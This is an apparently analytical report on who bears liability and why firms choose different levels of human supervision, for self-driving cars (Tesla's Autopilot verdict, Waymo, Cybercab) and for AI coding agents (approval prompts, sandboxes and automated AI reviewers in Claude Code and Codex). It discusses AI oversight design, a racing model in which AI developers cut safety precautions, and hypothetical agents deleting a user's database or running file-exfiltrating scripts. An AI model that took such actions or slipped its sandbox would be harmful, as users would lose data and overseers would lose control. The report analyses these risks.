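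The plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million on 30 May 2025, and Tesla refused, according to Reuters' *Tesla rejected $60 million settlement before losing $243 million Autopilot verdict* (2025). If Tesla had expected a defeat to cost $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if it thought the chance of defeat was below about 25%. It probably expected a smaller award, and it may have feared that a large settlement would attract more claims. Either way, the refusal is evidence of what Tesla thought about juries rather than about Autopilot.

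On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the total compensation as $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's third came to about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for which it had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

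Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as Insurance Journal reported. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation. "Net" presumably means Tesla's own share, because three times the full $129 million would be more than the jury awarded. On that reading, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and Tesla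 would owe about $170 million in all.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis because the jury mainly blamed the driver. But a company can be responsible for a third of a crash and still have acted recklessly. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026).

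### How far a supervising driver protects the maker

McGee took two-thirds of the blame, which saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation because Florida normally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Hanson Bridgett notes that a driverless vehicle has no human driver to take that share. But the punitive damages were more than twice what Tesla saved, and in total it owes nearly twice what the jury thought the whole harm was worth. The plaintiffs had based their case largely on how Tesla designed and marketed a supervised system.

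The verdict weakens the idea that a supervising driver protects the maker from liability, because the plaintiffs used the driver's failure in their case against Tesla. The company had warned drivers to pay attention, but its records showed that McGee repeatedly hadn't. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed for such foreseeable carelessness. A maker that knows its customers supervise badly can therefore worsen its legal position by relying on them. Monitoring drivers less is also legally risky, since the plaintiffs named weak driver monitoring as a defect too.

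Still, this was one jury, and the appeals court may reverse it. Many victims never sue, and those who do may struggle to get evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs in this case that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside expert managed to retrieve it, and in October 2025 the judge penalised the company for wilful violations, as Electrek reported. If only one serious crash in twenty led to a judgment like this one, and Tesla paid nothing for the rest, it would still pay for only about 9% of the harm overall. (The one in twenty is invented.)

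That share is probably rising. Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), and dozens were still in the courts. In February 2026, the company agreed to drop the Autopilot name to avoid a suspension of its sales in California, where a judge had found its marketing misleading.

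Greater liability for supervised cars could push a firm towards driverless ones, because keeping the driver would reduce its liability by less. In the earlier decision model, when the firm's share of liability for harm from supervised cars rises from a tenth to a half, the highest crash rate at which it will remove the driver rises from 0.12 to 0.20 per million miles. A rule meant to penalise firms for careless supervised products could therefore lead the same firm to launch a driverless product earlier, at a crash rate it would previously have considered too dangerous.

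But the firm could improve its supervision instead. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The first two would be much easier to add than the ability to drive without a person. If those two features halved the crash rate under supervision, the model's threshold would fall back from 0.20 to 0.15.

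The Chamber and its allies expect firms to respond in a third way, by abandoning driver-assistance features. They argue that none of the three technologies was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that a car that brakes for more hazards will also brake for some that don't exist. The last point is serious because emergency braking has better evidence behind it than automated steering does, and a maker that fears paying for every hazard its brakes miss might offer less of it. The argument is weaker for blocking use on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already had such a block for Super Cruise, its hands-free system, so the feature was evidently practical even if few cars had it.

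### Liability and the retreat from Level 3

If liability explained most of the differences between firms, its effect should be clearest at Level 3, where the maker takes on the driver's responsibility in return for the price of an optional feature. Mercedes accepted that responsibility, then dropped Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class in January 2026. BMW confirmed in March that it would drop its own system too.

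Neither company gave liability as its main reason. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand was still too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed, according to S&P Global. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and American regulation, which requires certification state by state. The German newspaper Handelsblatt, as cited by EVMagz, attributed the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand.

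These reasons are plausible. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather, and with a car ahead to follow, according to ArenaEV. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, often switched themselves off, and were mainly useful for reading email in traffic jams. Mercedes also had trouble with Luminar, one of its suppliers of lidar, the laser sensors the system relied on.

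The timing also counts against liability as the main explanation. Mercedes knew about the legal risk when it made its promise in 2022, and nothing suggests that the risk grew sharply before January 2026. But a new Level 2 system had become available that does more and costs less. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi. A company that mainly feared paying for crashes would be unlikely to plan to take responsibility at twice the speed.

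Firms have an incentive, however, to understate their wish to avoid liability. An executive can sound prudent by calling a system unprofitable, but saying that the company doesn't want to pay for the system's crashes invites questions about safety. Outside analysts mention liability more readily. The research company TechInsights (2026) says that the industry outside China sees Level 3 as a commercial "liability trap".

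Liability may also explain some of the reasons the companies gave. A maker that expects to pay for crashes will want extra sensors, long testing and low speeds. WardsAuto explains that turning Mercedes's new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require backups for the steering, brakes and power. Some of these precautions would be necessary even if the maker never paid for a crash, because no driver is ready to step in when a part fails. But the added equipment and testing make the system expensive, and the low speeds make it less useful, so part of what looks like weak demand is an indirect result of the maker's liability.

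Liability probably made Level 3 a worse product to sell, while weak demand and a better alternative explain why the companies gave up when they did. Liability would be a much stronger explanation if makers refused to sell a Level 3 system that customers wanted and that worked at full motorway speed and in most weather. Mercedes's planned system could provide that test.

A comparison with China can't settle the question, because demand, regulation and legal risk there all differ from Germany's. BAIC and Chang'an, two Chinese carmakers, are testing Level 3 cars on public roads at low speed and in a single lane. According to TechInsights, the state has permitted these trials to prepare for Level 4, and they are not commercial launches. The firms therefore don't need to show that customers will pay, and they have an official reason to take part. The trials suggest that carmakers will accept Level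 3 when the state wants it.

### Who answers for a privately owned Cybercab

In November 2026, Tesla began inviting some customers to buy a Cybercab for their own use, for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. Owners cannot drive the car themselves. Musk said on 3 December that Tesla planned to sell a small number that month.

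In February, CleanTechnica (2026) asked whether Cybercab owners would need their own insurance or whether Tesla would finally take full legal responsibility. No court has had to decide such a case, and the answer may depend on what went wrong. If the software misjudges a junction, the owner has done nothing a court could call careless driving, so the victim's lawyers would pursue Tesla, which designed the car and supplies the software. If the car crashes because its owner ignored worn tyres or a safety recall, the owner could share the liability. If a Tesla employee remotely moving a stuck Cybercab hits someone, Tesla would ordinarily be liable for the employee's mistake, as a taxi company would.

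Texas, where the first Cybercabs went into service, has a rule about who counts as the operator, but it doesn't settle who is liable. Reyes Law (2026), a personal injury firm, says state law treats the automated driving system itself as the operator. Software can't pay a fine or a claim, so a person or company has to be responsible for it. The original 2017 rule made the owner of the driving system responsible, but only for the purposes of traffic law. Waymo clearly owns the system in its cars. A Cybercab buyer owns the car but pays for the software by the month, so the buyer and Tesla could each argue that the other owns the system.

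Tesla could use its sales contract to make buyers carry insurance or reimburse it for claims. This might decide who finally pays, but an injured pedestrian could still sue Tesla. An insurer that had paid such a claim would also have good reason to pursue Tesla, a company worth $1.68 trillion, if it could recover the money.

A separate dispute with the American road safety regulator could affect these cases. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the regulator is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no human controls. An exemption from existing safety rules would limit how many Tesla could make, but Tesla maintains that the car meets those rules and does not need one. If the regulator disagrees, victims will be able to argue that the car should not have been on the road in its current form.

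### When nobody can pay for the harm

Making a firm liable gives it the right incentive only if it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm with fewer assets than the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm. The firm can lose no more than it owns, so it treats any larger harm as no worse than bankruptcy.

In Shavell's model, a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x). The firm chooses x to minimise x + p(x) × L, where L is the most it could have to pay, which is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. For society, L should be the full harm.

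Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening. A safeguard that costs $30 million would halve that chance. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $1 billion in assets would save only $5 million in expected payments, so it won't buy the safeguard. A firm with $4 billion would save $20 million and wouldn't buy it either. (All these figures are invented.)

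The example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing. If courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, the $4 billion firm would buy it, because spending $30 million would avoid an expected payment of $40 million. The $1 billion firm still wouldn't, because it would avoid only $10 million. Shavell found that a negligence rule can deter some firms that strict liability doesn't, although neither rule deters a firm with few enough assets.

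Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem. A firm that could escape most of a judgment through bankruptcy has little reason to insure against it unless the law requires it to. If an insurer can't observe how careful a firm is, the firm won't get a lower premium for taking more care.

The $243 million verdict against Tesla is about 0.014% of the company's market value, so ordinary crashes won't bankrupt it. One bad crash could bankrupt a start-up with a few dozen robotaxis. If such a start-up removes its safety drivers, that is weaker evidence of confidence than if a rich firm does the same, because the start-up has less to lose if it is wrong.

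Supervisors can also lack the money or insurance to pay damages. Florida requires most drivers to carry only $10,000 of insurance for damage to other people's property and $10,000 for their own injuries. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial for an undisclosed sum, but few drivers could have paid the $86 million that matched his share of the blame. When the law assigns most of the fault to a driver who can't pay, the victims bear most of the loss, and the maker has little reason to prevent it.

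The problem is worst for the disasters that AI companies warn about. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale described in Anthropic's prospectus, and there might be no working court to order payment. The threat of lawsuits may lead an AI developer to take more care to prevent password leaks, but it can't give them enough reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Who pays for an AI agent's mistakes

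Contracts matter more for everyday mistakes by AI agents than they do for cars, because the person an agent harms is often the customer. If a coding agent deletes a database that its user needs, the developer's terms, which the user has accepted, usually leave the user with most of the loss.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for actions its models took for them. OpenAI was less direct about actions in its terms from the same period, but told users to evaluate the system's output, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. Both companies limited their liability to consumers to $100 or the customer's recent payments, whichever was greater. Anthropic counted payments from the previous six months, and OpenAI counted payments for the service from the previous twelve. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240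 from OpenAI, regardless of the damage. Their standard business terms limited most claims to a year's fees, although both companies offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims.

Such terms break the link between supervision and liability that exists for cars. When a carmaker removes the driver, it loses the person who would have taken much of the blame. When Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer of its coding agent, a clause like the one in its 2025 terms would still have left the user responsible, even for an action that no person had seen. The user gets something close to Level 3 automation but keeps the liability of a Level 2 driver. Because removing the supervisor adds little to the developer's legal exposure, it is weaker evidence of the developer's confidence than it would be of a carmaker's. Liability also cannot explain much of the difference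 between Claude Code and Codex, since the two companies' terms are so similar.

These contracts don't bind outsiders. If an agent publishes a stranger's medical records, the stranger can sue the user, the user's employer or the developer under ordinary law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or shared the fault with somebody else. The law appears broad enough to include driving software, but it would not have stopped Tesla from blaming McGee.

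AB 316 has been in force for less than a year, so appeal courts have had little chance to interpret it. The argument it rules out resembles one Air Canada made in a small case before a British Columbia tribunal in 2024. The airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. Courts were already likely to be sceptical of such arguments, so AB 316 may change few results.

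The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and the maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability. A contractual limit of $100 or six months' fees would therefore have no effect on a claim under the directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

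But the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family could have a claim if an agent wiped its photographs, but a company that lost its customer database could not. Contracts and national law therefore still govern most of the damage that a coding agent is likely to do at work.

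The directive matters more for supervised cars. Under it, as under the 1985 directive it replaces, a maker can't pay a victim less because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car defective after a crash like McGee's, the maker could owe the bystanders full compensation and have to try to recover part of it from the driver. The maker would bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay, although European courts would be unlikely to add anything like the $200 million in punitive damages.

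Victims will also find it easier to obtain evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. If a carmaker withheld crash data, the court could therefore find its car defective even if the victim had not found an independent researcher to recover the data.

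## Competitive position: why one belief can lead to different products

Waymo and Tesla make money in different ways, which alone could lead them to different levels of supervision even if their engineers agreed about every risk. Waymo sells rides. A ride with a paid employee at the wheel costs about as much to provide as an ordinary taxi ride, plus the sensors, so Waymo can earn little until it removes the employee. Tesla sells cars to people who pay for the software and supervise it for free.

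In the decision model, this difference appears as the extra profit per mile from removing the supervisor. Suppose, using invented figures, that both firms expect 0.2 serious crashes per million miles with or without a supervisor, and that each crash costs $5 million. Waymo would save $1.50 a mile in wages and pay for all the harm either way, so its threshold for removing the supervisor is 0.50 driverless crashes per million miles. Tesla might earn an extra $0.10 a mile from customers who no longer had to watch the road, but it would have to pay for all the harm instead of a tenth of it, so its threshold is 0.04. Waymo therefore removes the supervisor and Tesla keeps one, as they would with any shared estimate of the driverless crash rate between 0.04 and 0.50.

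In its own robotaxis, however, Tesla has to pay anyone who supervises from inside the car, so its incentives look much like Waymo's. One company can therefore sensibly run a driverless taxi service while requiring people who drive the cars it sells to watch the road.

### The two businesses in figures

Waymo's fleet figure below comes from a Semafor report, cited by Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The mileage is Waymo's own figure, and the quarterly growth comes from El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). For Tesla, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) gives the state's registration records, 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026) covers the third-quarter results, and Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* gives the supervised mileage.

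| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless fleet | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 | 1,507 cars registered in Texas in mid-November 2026, not all in service |
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million by the end of June 2026, growing by about 50 million a quarter | About 2 million by the end of September 2026 |
| Miles supervised by customers | None | Over 6 billion by October 2025 |
| Customers with the supervised system | None | 1.74 million at the end of September 2026 |
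| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |

Waymo can spread the cost of its sensors over many more miles than a private owner could. Its cars average roughly 50,000 miles a year each, about four times as many as a private American car. If the sensors cost $40,000 (an invented figure) and lasted five years, they would add 16 cents a mile to a robotaxi and 67 cents a mile to a private car. Almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so the robotaxi's cost per paid mile would be nearer 30 cents. Waymo doesn't publish its sensor costs, but it describes the newest set as far cheaper than the last and comparable in price to a high-end driver-assistance system.

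Tesla would have to put any extra sensor in every car it sells. It delivered 1.74 million cars in the four quarters to September 2026 and made an operating profit of about $3.5 billion. Adding $2,000 of hardware to each car would have eliminated that profit unless buyers covered the cost. A company in this position has a strong reason to believe that cameras are enough, whatever the engineering evidence. The $29,990 Cybercab also relies on cameras.

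Waymo can also choose where it operates. Its twelve largest service areas total about 3,900 square kilometres, or 0.04% of US land, according to Bloomberg estimates listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo expands these areas as it becomes ready, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla owners, by contrast, expect the system to work wherever they drive, and Tesla can sell it for nearly every road because the driver stays in charge.

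The supervised product is also doing well. Tesla's subscriptions have roughly doubled since early 2025, from 0.85 million to 1.74 million, and more than three-quarters of its new cars in North America come with a subscription. At $99 a month, the American price in early 2026, those subscriptions would bring in about $2.1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the count in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes people who paid once, up front. Tesla could lose this income if it removed the driver too early and a bad crash led regulators to restrict the software everywhere.

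### Whether rivals do better by staying apart

Rivals might also choose different products to reduce price competition. In *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1982) describe firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, and finally set prices. Customers agree on which product is better, but richer ones will pay more for higher quality. Two firms with identical products would undercut each other until neither made a profit. So one chooses to sell a worse product, even though the better one would cost no more to make, and both firms profit.

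If Waymo's driverless service is a better product than Tesla's supervised system, the model predicts that Tesla will keep its product different from Waymo's. For about ten years it did. But since June 2025 Tesla has been moving into Waymo's business, in several of the same cities. Mercedes and BMW have also gone against the prediction by leaving Level 3, where they had few competitors, for the crowded Level 2 market. Waymo, too, might move into Tesla's business, since it agreed with Toyota in April 2025 to explore putting its technology in privately owned cars.

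The model's assumptions don't fit this market well. It assumes that each customer buys only one of the products, but someone can own a Tesla and take a Waymo to the airport. It also assumes that quality is free, but driverless operation costs more to develop than driver assistance. Finally, firms in the model choose their quality only once, so a company that can't yet make the better product looks the same as one that prefers to sell the worse one. Tesla has been promising robotaxis since 2019, which suggests that it was never trying to set itself apart from competitors by offering less autonomy.

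### From employees on board to empty cars

In spring 2025 Musk planned to start a robotaxi service in Austin with ten to twenty Model Ys, according to heise online's *Autonomous driving*. The service opened on 22 June 2025 with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat of each car, watching the road. Quartz reported that in October Musk told investors he expected to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year, and to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas.

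Tesla counts miles driven without a monitor from 22 January 2026, three weeks after Musk's deadline. The change was gradual, and by July the cars had driven only 380,000 such miles. Tesla still began unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa that month. Bonk (2026) reported on 20 August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, about eight months later than Musk had suggested.

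The Cybercab joined the service on 3 September, and on 11 November the Model Ys in Dallas began running round the clock with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla had 420 autonomous cars registered in Texas at the start of September and 1,507 on 17 November, when it passed Waymo's 1,321. Registrations are a poor measure of service, however. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs by late November.

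At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla said its robotaxis had covered more than 10 million autonomous miles. Their unsupervised total was about 2 million at the end of September. Mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, but part of the jump may come from counting miles driven with a monitor on board. The service now covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘, so Tesla reached Musk's target for the end of 2025 roughly a year late.

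### Why Tesla changed course

New evidence about safety could explain the change, since employees watched the cars for seven months and Tesla presumably recorded every time they stepped in. But the unsupervised miles can't have justified removing the monitors, because they all came afterwards. They were also too few to justify the expansion to Florida, since by the rule of thumb used earlier, 380,000 miles without a serious crash would rule out only serious-crash rates above about 8 per million miles. Tesla must have relied on supervised miles, simulation or its engineers' judgement.

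Better technology may have mattered more. 凤凰网科技 reports that version 15 of Tesla's software, released to North American customers on 21 November 2026, handles critical safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version, by Tesla's own measure. This may help explain the rapid growth in November if the robotaxis received the software early, but it can't explain what Tesla did in January.

Tesla was also under pressure from investors. Its third-quarter operating profit fell 56% from a year earlier, and its income from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules, fell 73%. Investors value the company at nearly 500 times its operating profit over the past four quarters, so they are evidently paying for businesses that hardly exist yet. Musk has a personal stake too, because the pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes targets of one million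 robotaxis in commercial operation and ten million subscriptions to the driving software. Waymo had also begun carrying passengers in Austin without anyone at the wheel before Tesla's service opened.

Pressure alone doesn't explain the timing. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which would have delighted investors, but the cars weren't ready. Tesla also missed the date it had given investors for removing its monitors. These delays suggest that Tesla was held back, probably by the performance of its software. Pressure probably explains why Tesla wanted a driverless service so badly, but the company got one in 2026 because the software had improved.

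Regulation explains some of the remaining differences. In July 2026, Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver in each car, while its services in Texas and Florida were removing their safety monitors. The same management ran all of these services, but California requires a separate permit for driverless cars, and Tesla was operating there under a permit for chauffeured vehicles. Tesla would therefore have seemed much less confident to someone who saw only its Bay Area service than to someone who saw only its Austin service.

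### When it pays to wait

A firm may keep its supervisors even when it expects a driverless launch to be profitable. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that the right to invest later can be worth more than investing now. Their argument requires that the investment is hard to undo, the firm will learn more by waiting, and the opportunity will remain.

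Suppose a driverless launch has an even chance of earning $10 billion or losing $6 billion, depending on how safe the software proves. Launching now is worth $2 billion on average. If the firm could find out in a year which case it was in, it would launch only in the good case, and waiting would be worth $5 billion. Waiting stops being worthwhile if rivals would take so much of the market in that year that the $10 billion fell below $4 billion. (These numbers are invented and ignore interest.)

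Two firms with the same beliefs could thus wait different lengths of time before launching. Tesla collects subscriptions while it waits, so delay costs it less. Waymo has no other product and has to keep paying its engineers with investors' money. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The theory predicts that firms with a profitable supervised product will launch later, and that firms will begin with small trials they can easily reverse.

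The industry shows much of this pattern. Waymo removed the driver years before Tesla did, and Tesla began with a handful of cars in one city. General Motors, which sells a popular hands-free system, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and put its effort into driver assistance. Tesla's Cybercab fits less well, because Tesla made its least reversible investment before it had much of a driverless record. By July 2026 it had installed the capacity to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, while its unsupervised cars had covered 380,000 miles. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so Tesla can't sell it as a supervised car if the software isn't good enough. Tesla was either already confident or afraid that waiting would leave the market to Waymo.

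### The "false summit" dispute

Waiting is worthwhile only if a firm learns something from it, and Waymo argues that supervised driving doesn't teach a firm what it needs to know. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the source of its "false summit" remark about driver assistance, the company says a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because people and simulations may unintentionally make unfamiliar situations easier. For example, when a driver prevents a crash by braking early because a cyclist looks unsteady, the engineers can't see what the software would have done.

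Tesla's case for a supervised fleet is that it encounters more rare events. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have happened about 27 times in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, but about 600 times in the 6 billion miles that Tesla's customers had driven with its software by October 2025. Tesla's cars also travel on roads that Waymo has never mapped. When a driver takes over, engineers can use the recording to find where the software needs work, and simulation to estimate what it would have done next. Waymo, however, can see more clearly how its own software handles rare events.

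Waymo's argument is persuasive about the last stage of development, since only a driverless car can show how it performs without human help. It is less persuasive about the earlier stages. Waymo's own cars drove for years with employees at the wheel, and Waymo doesn't explain in its post why supervised miles are useful with a trained employee but lead to a false summit with a customer. The 2012 motorway trial showed Google that volunteers stop watching the road, but not that engineers can't learn from the miles those volunteers drive.

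The dispute between Waymo and Tesla also involves several separate questions, and each company could be right about some and wrong about others. Waymo says that cameras alone aren't enough and that detailed maps help a car where visibility is poor. It also objects to "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily see how such a model made a decision. Waymo has a separate safety system check each planned path before the car follows it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Tesla uses cameras and an end-to-end model and has developed its software from driver assistance. If Tesla's approach failed, any of these choices could be the reason. A company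 could also combine them differently, for example by starting from driver assistance and adding lidar.

Waymo and Tesla each gain if people believe them. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour a company with its long driverless record. Newer rivals such as Wayve and Waabi, which also use end-to-end systems, would have to drive for years to catch up. If Tesla is believed, every car it sells is both a source of training data and a potential robotaxi, which helps to justify its share price and subscriptions. Tesla has had difficulty with the robotaxi claim. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that the company passed over a question about upgrading cars with its older computer, on the same call in which it promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

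Waymo would be wrong about the false summit if Tesla's cars drove tens of millions of miles in many cities with nobody on board, without remote staff watching each car, and with a serious crash rate close to Waymo's. Ten million miles without a serious crash would be a start, but would rule out only rates above 0.3 per million miles. Success in customers' cars outside mapped zones would be stronger evidence. Waymo could reply that Tesla's robotaxi software had become a purpose-built system, which would be hard to disprove because "purpose-built" is vague.

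The strongest evidence against Tesla's approach would be a crash rate that stopped improving as supervised miles kept growing. Adding lidar would also count against it. Tesla's reliance on mapped zones is already a partial concession, since it originally promised a car that could drive itself anywhere. Missing its target of the second quarter of 2027 for customers' cars would be weaker evidence, because Tesla has missed many such dates and later delivered some of what it promised. Lambert, who is usually critical of Tesla, thinks Waymo is clearly ahead but doesn't know whether it is right about the path.

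### Racing at the expense of safety

Competition could also lead firms to remove supervisors before they think it is safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

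Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. A team's safety level, s, is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins, and e measures how much the teams care about losing. If the leader chooses s, its rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the rival, and staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The rival stays behind only if that is worth at least as much as overtaking, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.6 reduces it to 40%. If the teams care half as much about losing, so that e = 0.5, the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 is 60%.

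In the model, close races are more dangerous than one-sided ones. Adding teams can also raise the risk, and so can giving teams better information about one another, because a leader who knows that a rival is close will cut its precautions. Every team fully understands the danger, so the winner's haste is not a sign of confidence.

Two assumptions that make this race so dangerous don't hold for robotaxis. Several companies can share the market, as Waymo and Tesla do in Austin, and a disaster mainly harms its victims and the company that caused it. Cruise lost its permits in 2023 while Waymo continued operating and expanded, so a firm that cuts precautions to get ahead may instead lose the market to its rival. The assumptions fit the development of very powerful AI better, since one firm's mistake could harm everyone.

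The behaviour of the firms that trailed Waymo partly supports the model. Uber halved the staff in its test cars when its results were poor, Cruise expanded across San Francisco with a known weakness around children, and Tesla entered three Florida cities with very few driverless miles. But the winner's curse would produce the same pattern, since a firm that overestimates its software will also launch with a short track record. Waymo's growth doesn't seem to have come from a close race. It had no close rival on American streets between Cruise's suspension in October 2023 and Tesla's launch in June 2025, and its service grew to about 250,000 paid rides a week in that time.

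## How makers of AI agents decide when a person must approve an action

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to similar customers on similar contract terms, but they began with different rules about when the agent must stop and ask for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code asked before it wrote a file or ran a command. Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex asked only when it needed to leave its sandbox, which usually limited it to the project's folder and blocked network access.

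### Two theories of where the risk lies

Suppose an agent fixing a bug edits ten files, runs a test script and downloads a missing component. Under the original rules, Claude Code would have asked about all twelve steps and Codex only about the download, so Claude Code looks more cautious when judged by the number of requests. If the test script contained harmful code that tried to send the company's files to an outside server, and the developer approved the script without reading it, the script could use the network freely in Claude Code unless the developer had turned on the optional sandbox. In Codex, the operating system would block the connection even if the developer noticed nothing.

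Claude Code's rules relied on a person to judge each action, while Codex's relied on limits that apply even when nobody is paying attention. OpenAI tells users they are trusting that the agent "is operating inside enforced limits", not just trusting its intentions.

Codex's design also tolerates most damage inside the folder because the developer can undo it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting the agent edit freely in folders under version control, a system that records changes so that people can reverse them. For other folders, it recommends read-only access. Codex also prevents the agent from altering the version-control records.

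Each approach has a weakness. Codex's rules allow actions inside the folder that cause harm the developer can't undo, such as losing work not yet recorded, or doesn't notice, such as adding an insecure line of code that later goes live. Claude Code required approval for such actions, but from people who approve nearly everything. A firm would prefer Codex's design if it expected most serious harm to happen outside the folder and doubted that people pay attention to approval prompts. It would prefer Claude Code's if it worried about harm to the project and trusted developers to read the prompts. The two firms could choose these different defaults even if they expected their models to make equally many mistakes, so the defaults don't show which firm was more confident in its technology.

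### From option to default in 2026

Both companies added automated review as an option in spring 2026. In the table below, the April date comes from Trębacz and colleagues, and the June date from Anthropic (2026). *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the August release of Codex. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported Anthropic's change of default on the day it happened. The September dates come from Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code.

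| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as an option, first to Team customers |
| Late April | OpenAI offers its automated reviewer, Auto-review, as an option in Codex |
| Early June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can opt in to auto mode |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode generally available in Claude Code |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces its new default; OpenAI adds a simpler way to switch Auto-review on |
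| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for individual and Team plans |
| 25–28 September | Auto mode becomes the default for Enterprise plans and cloud providers |
| Late October | Anthropic begins to make it the default in most other Claude apps, for individual and Team plans |

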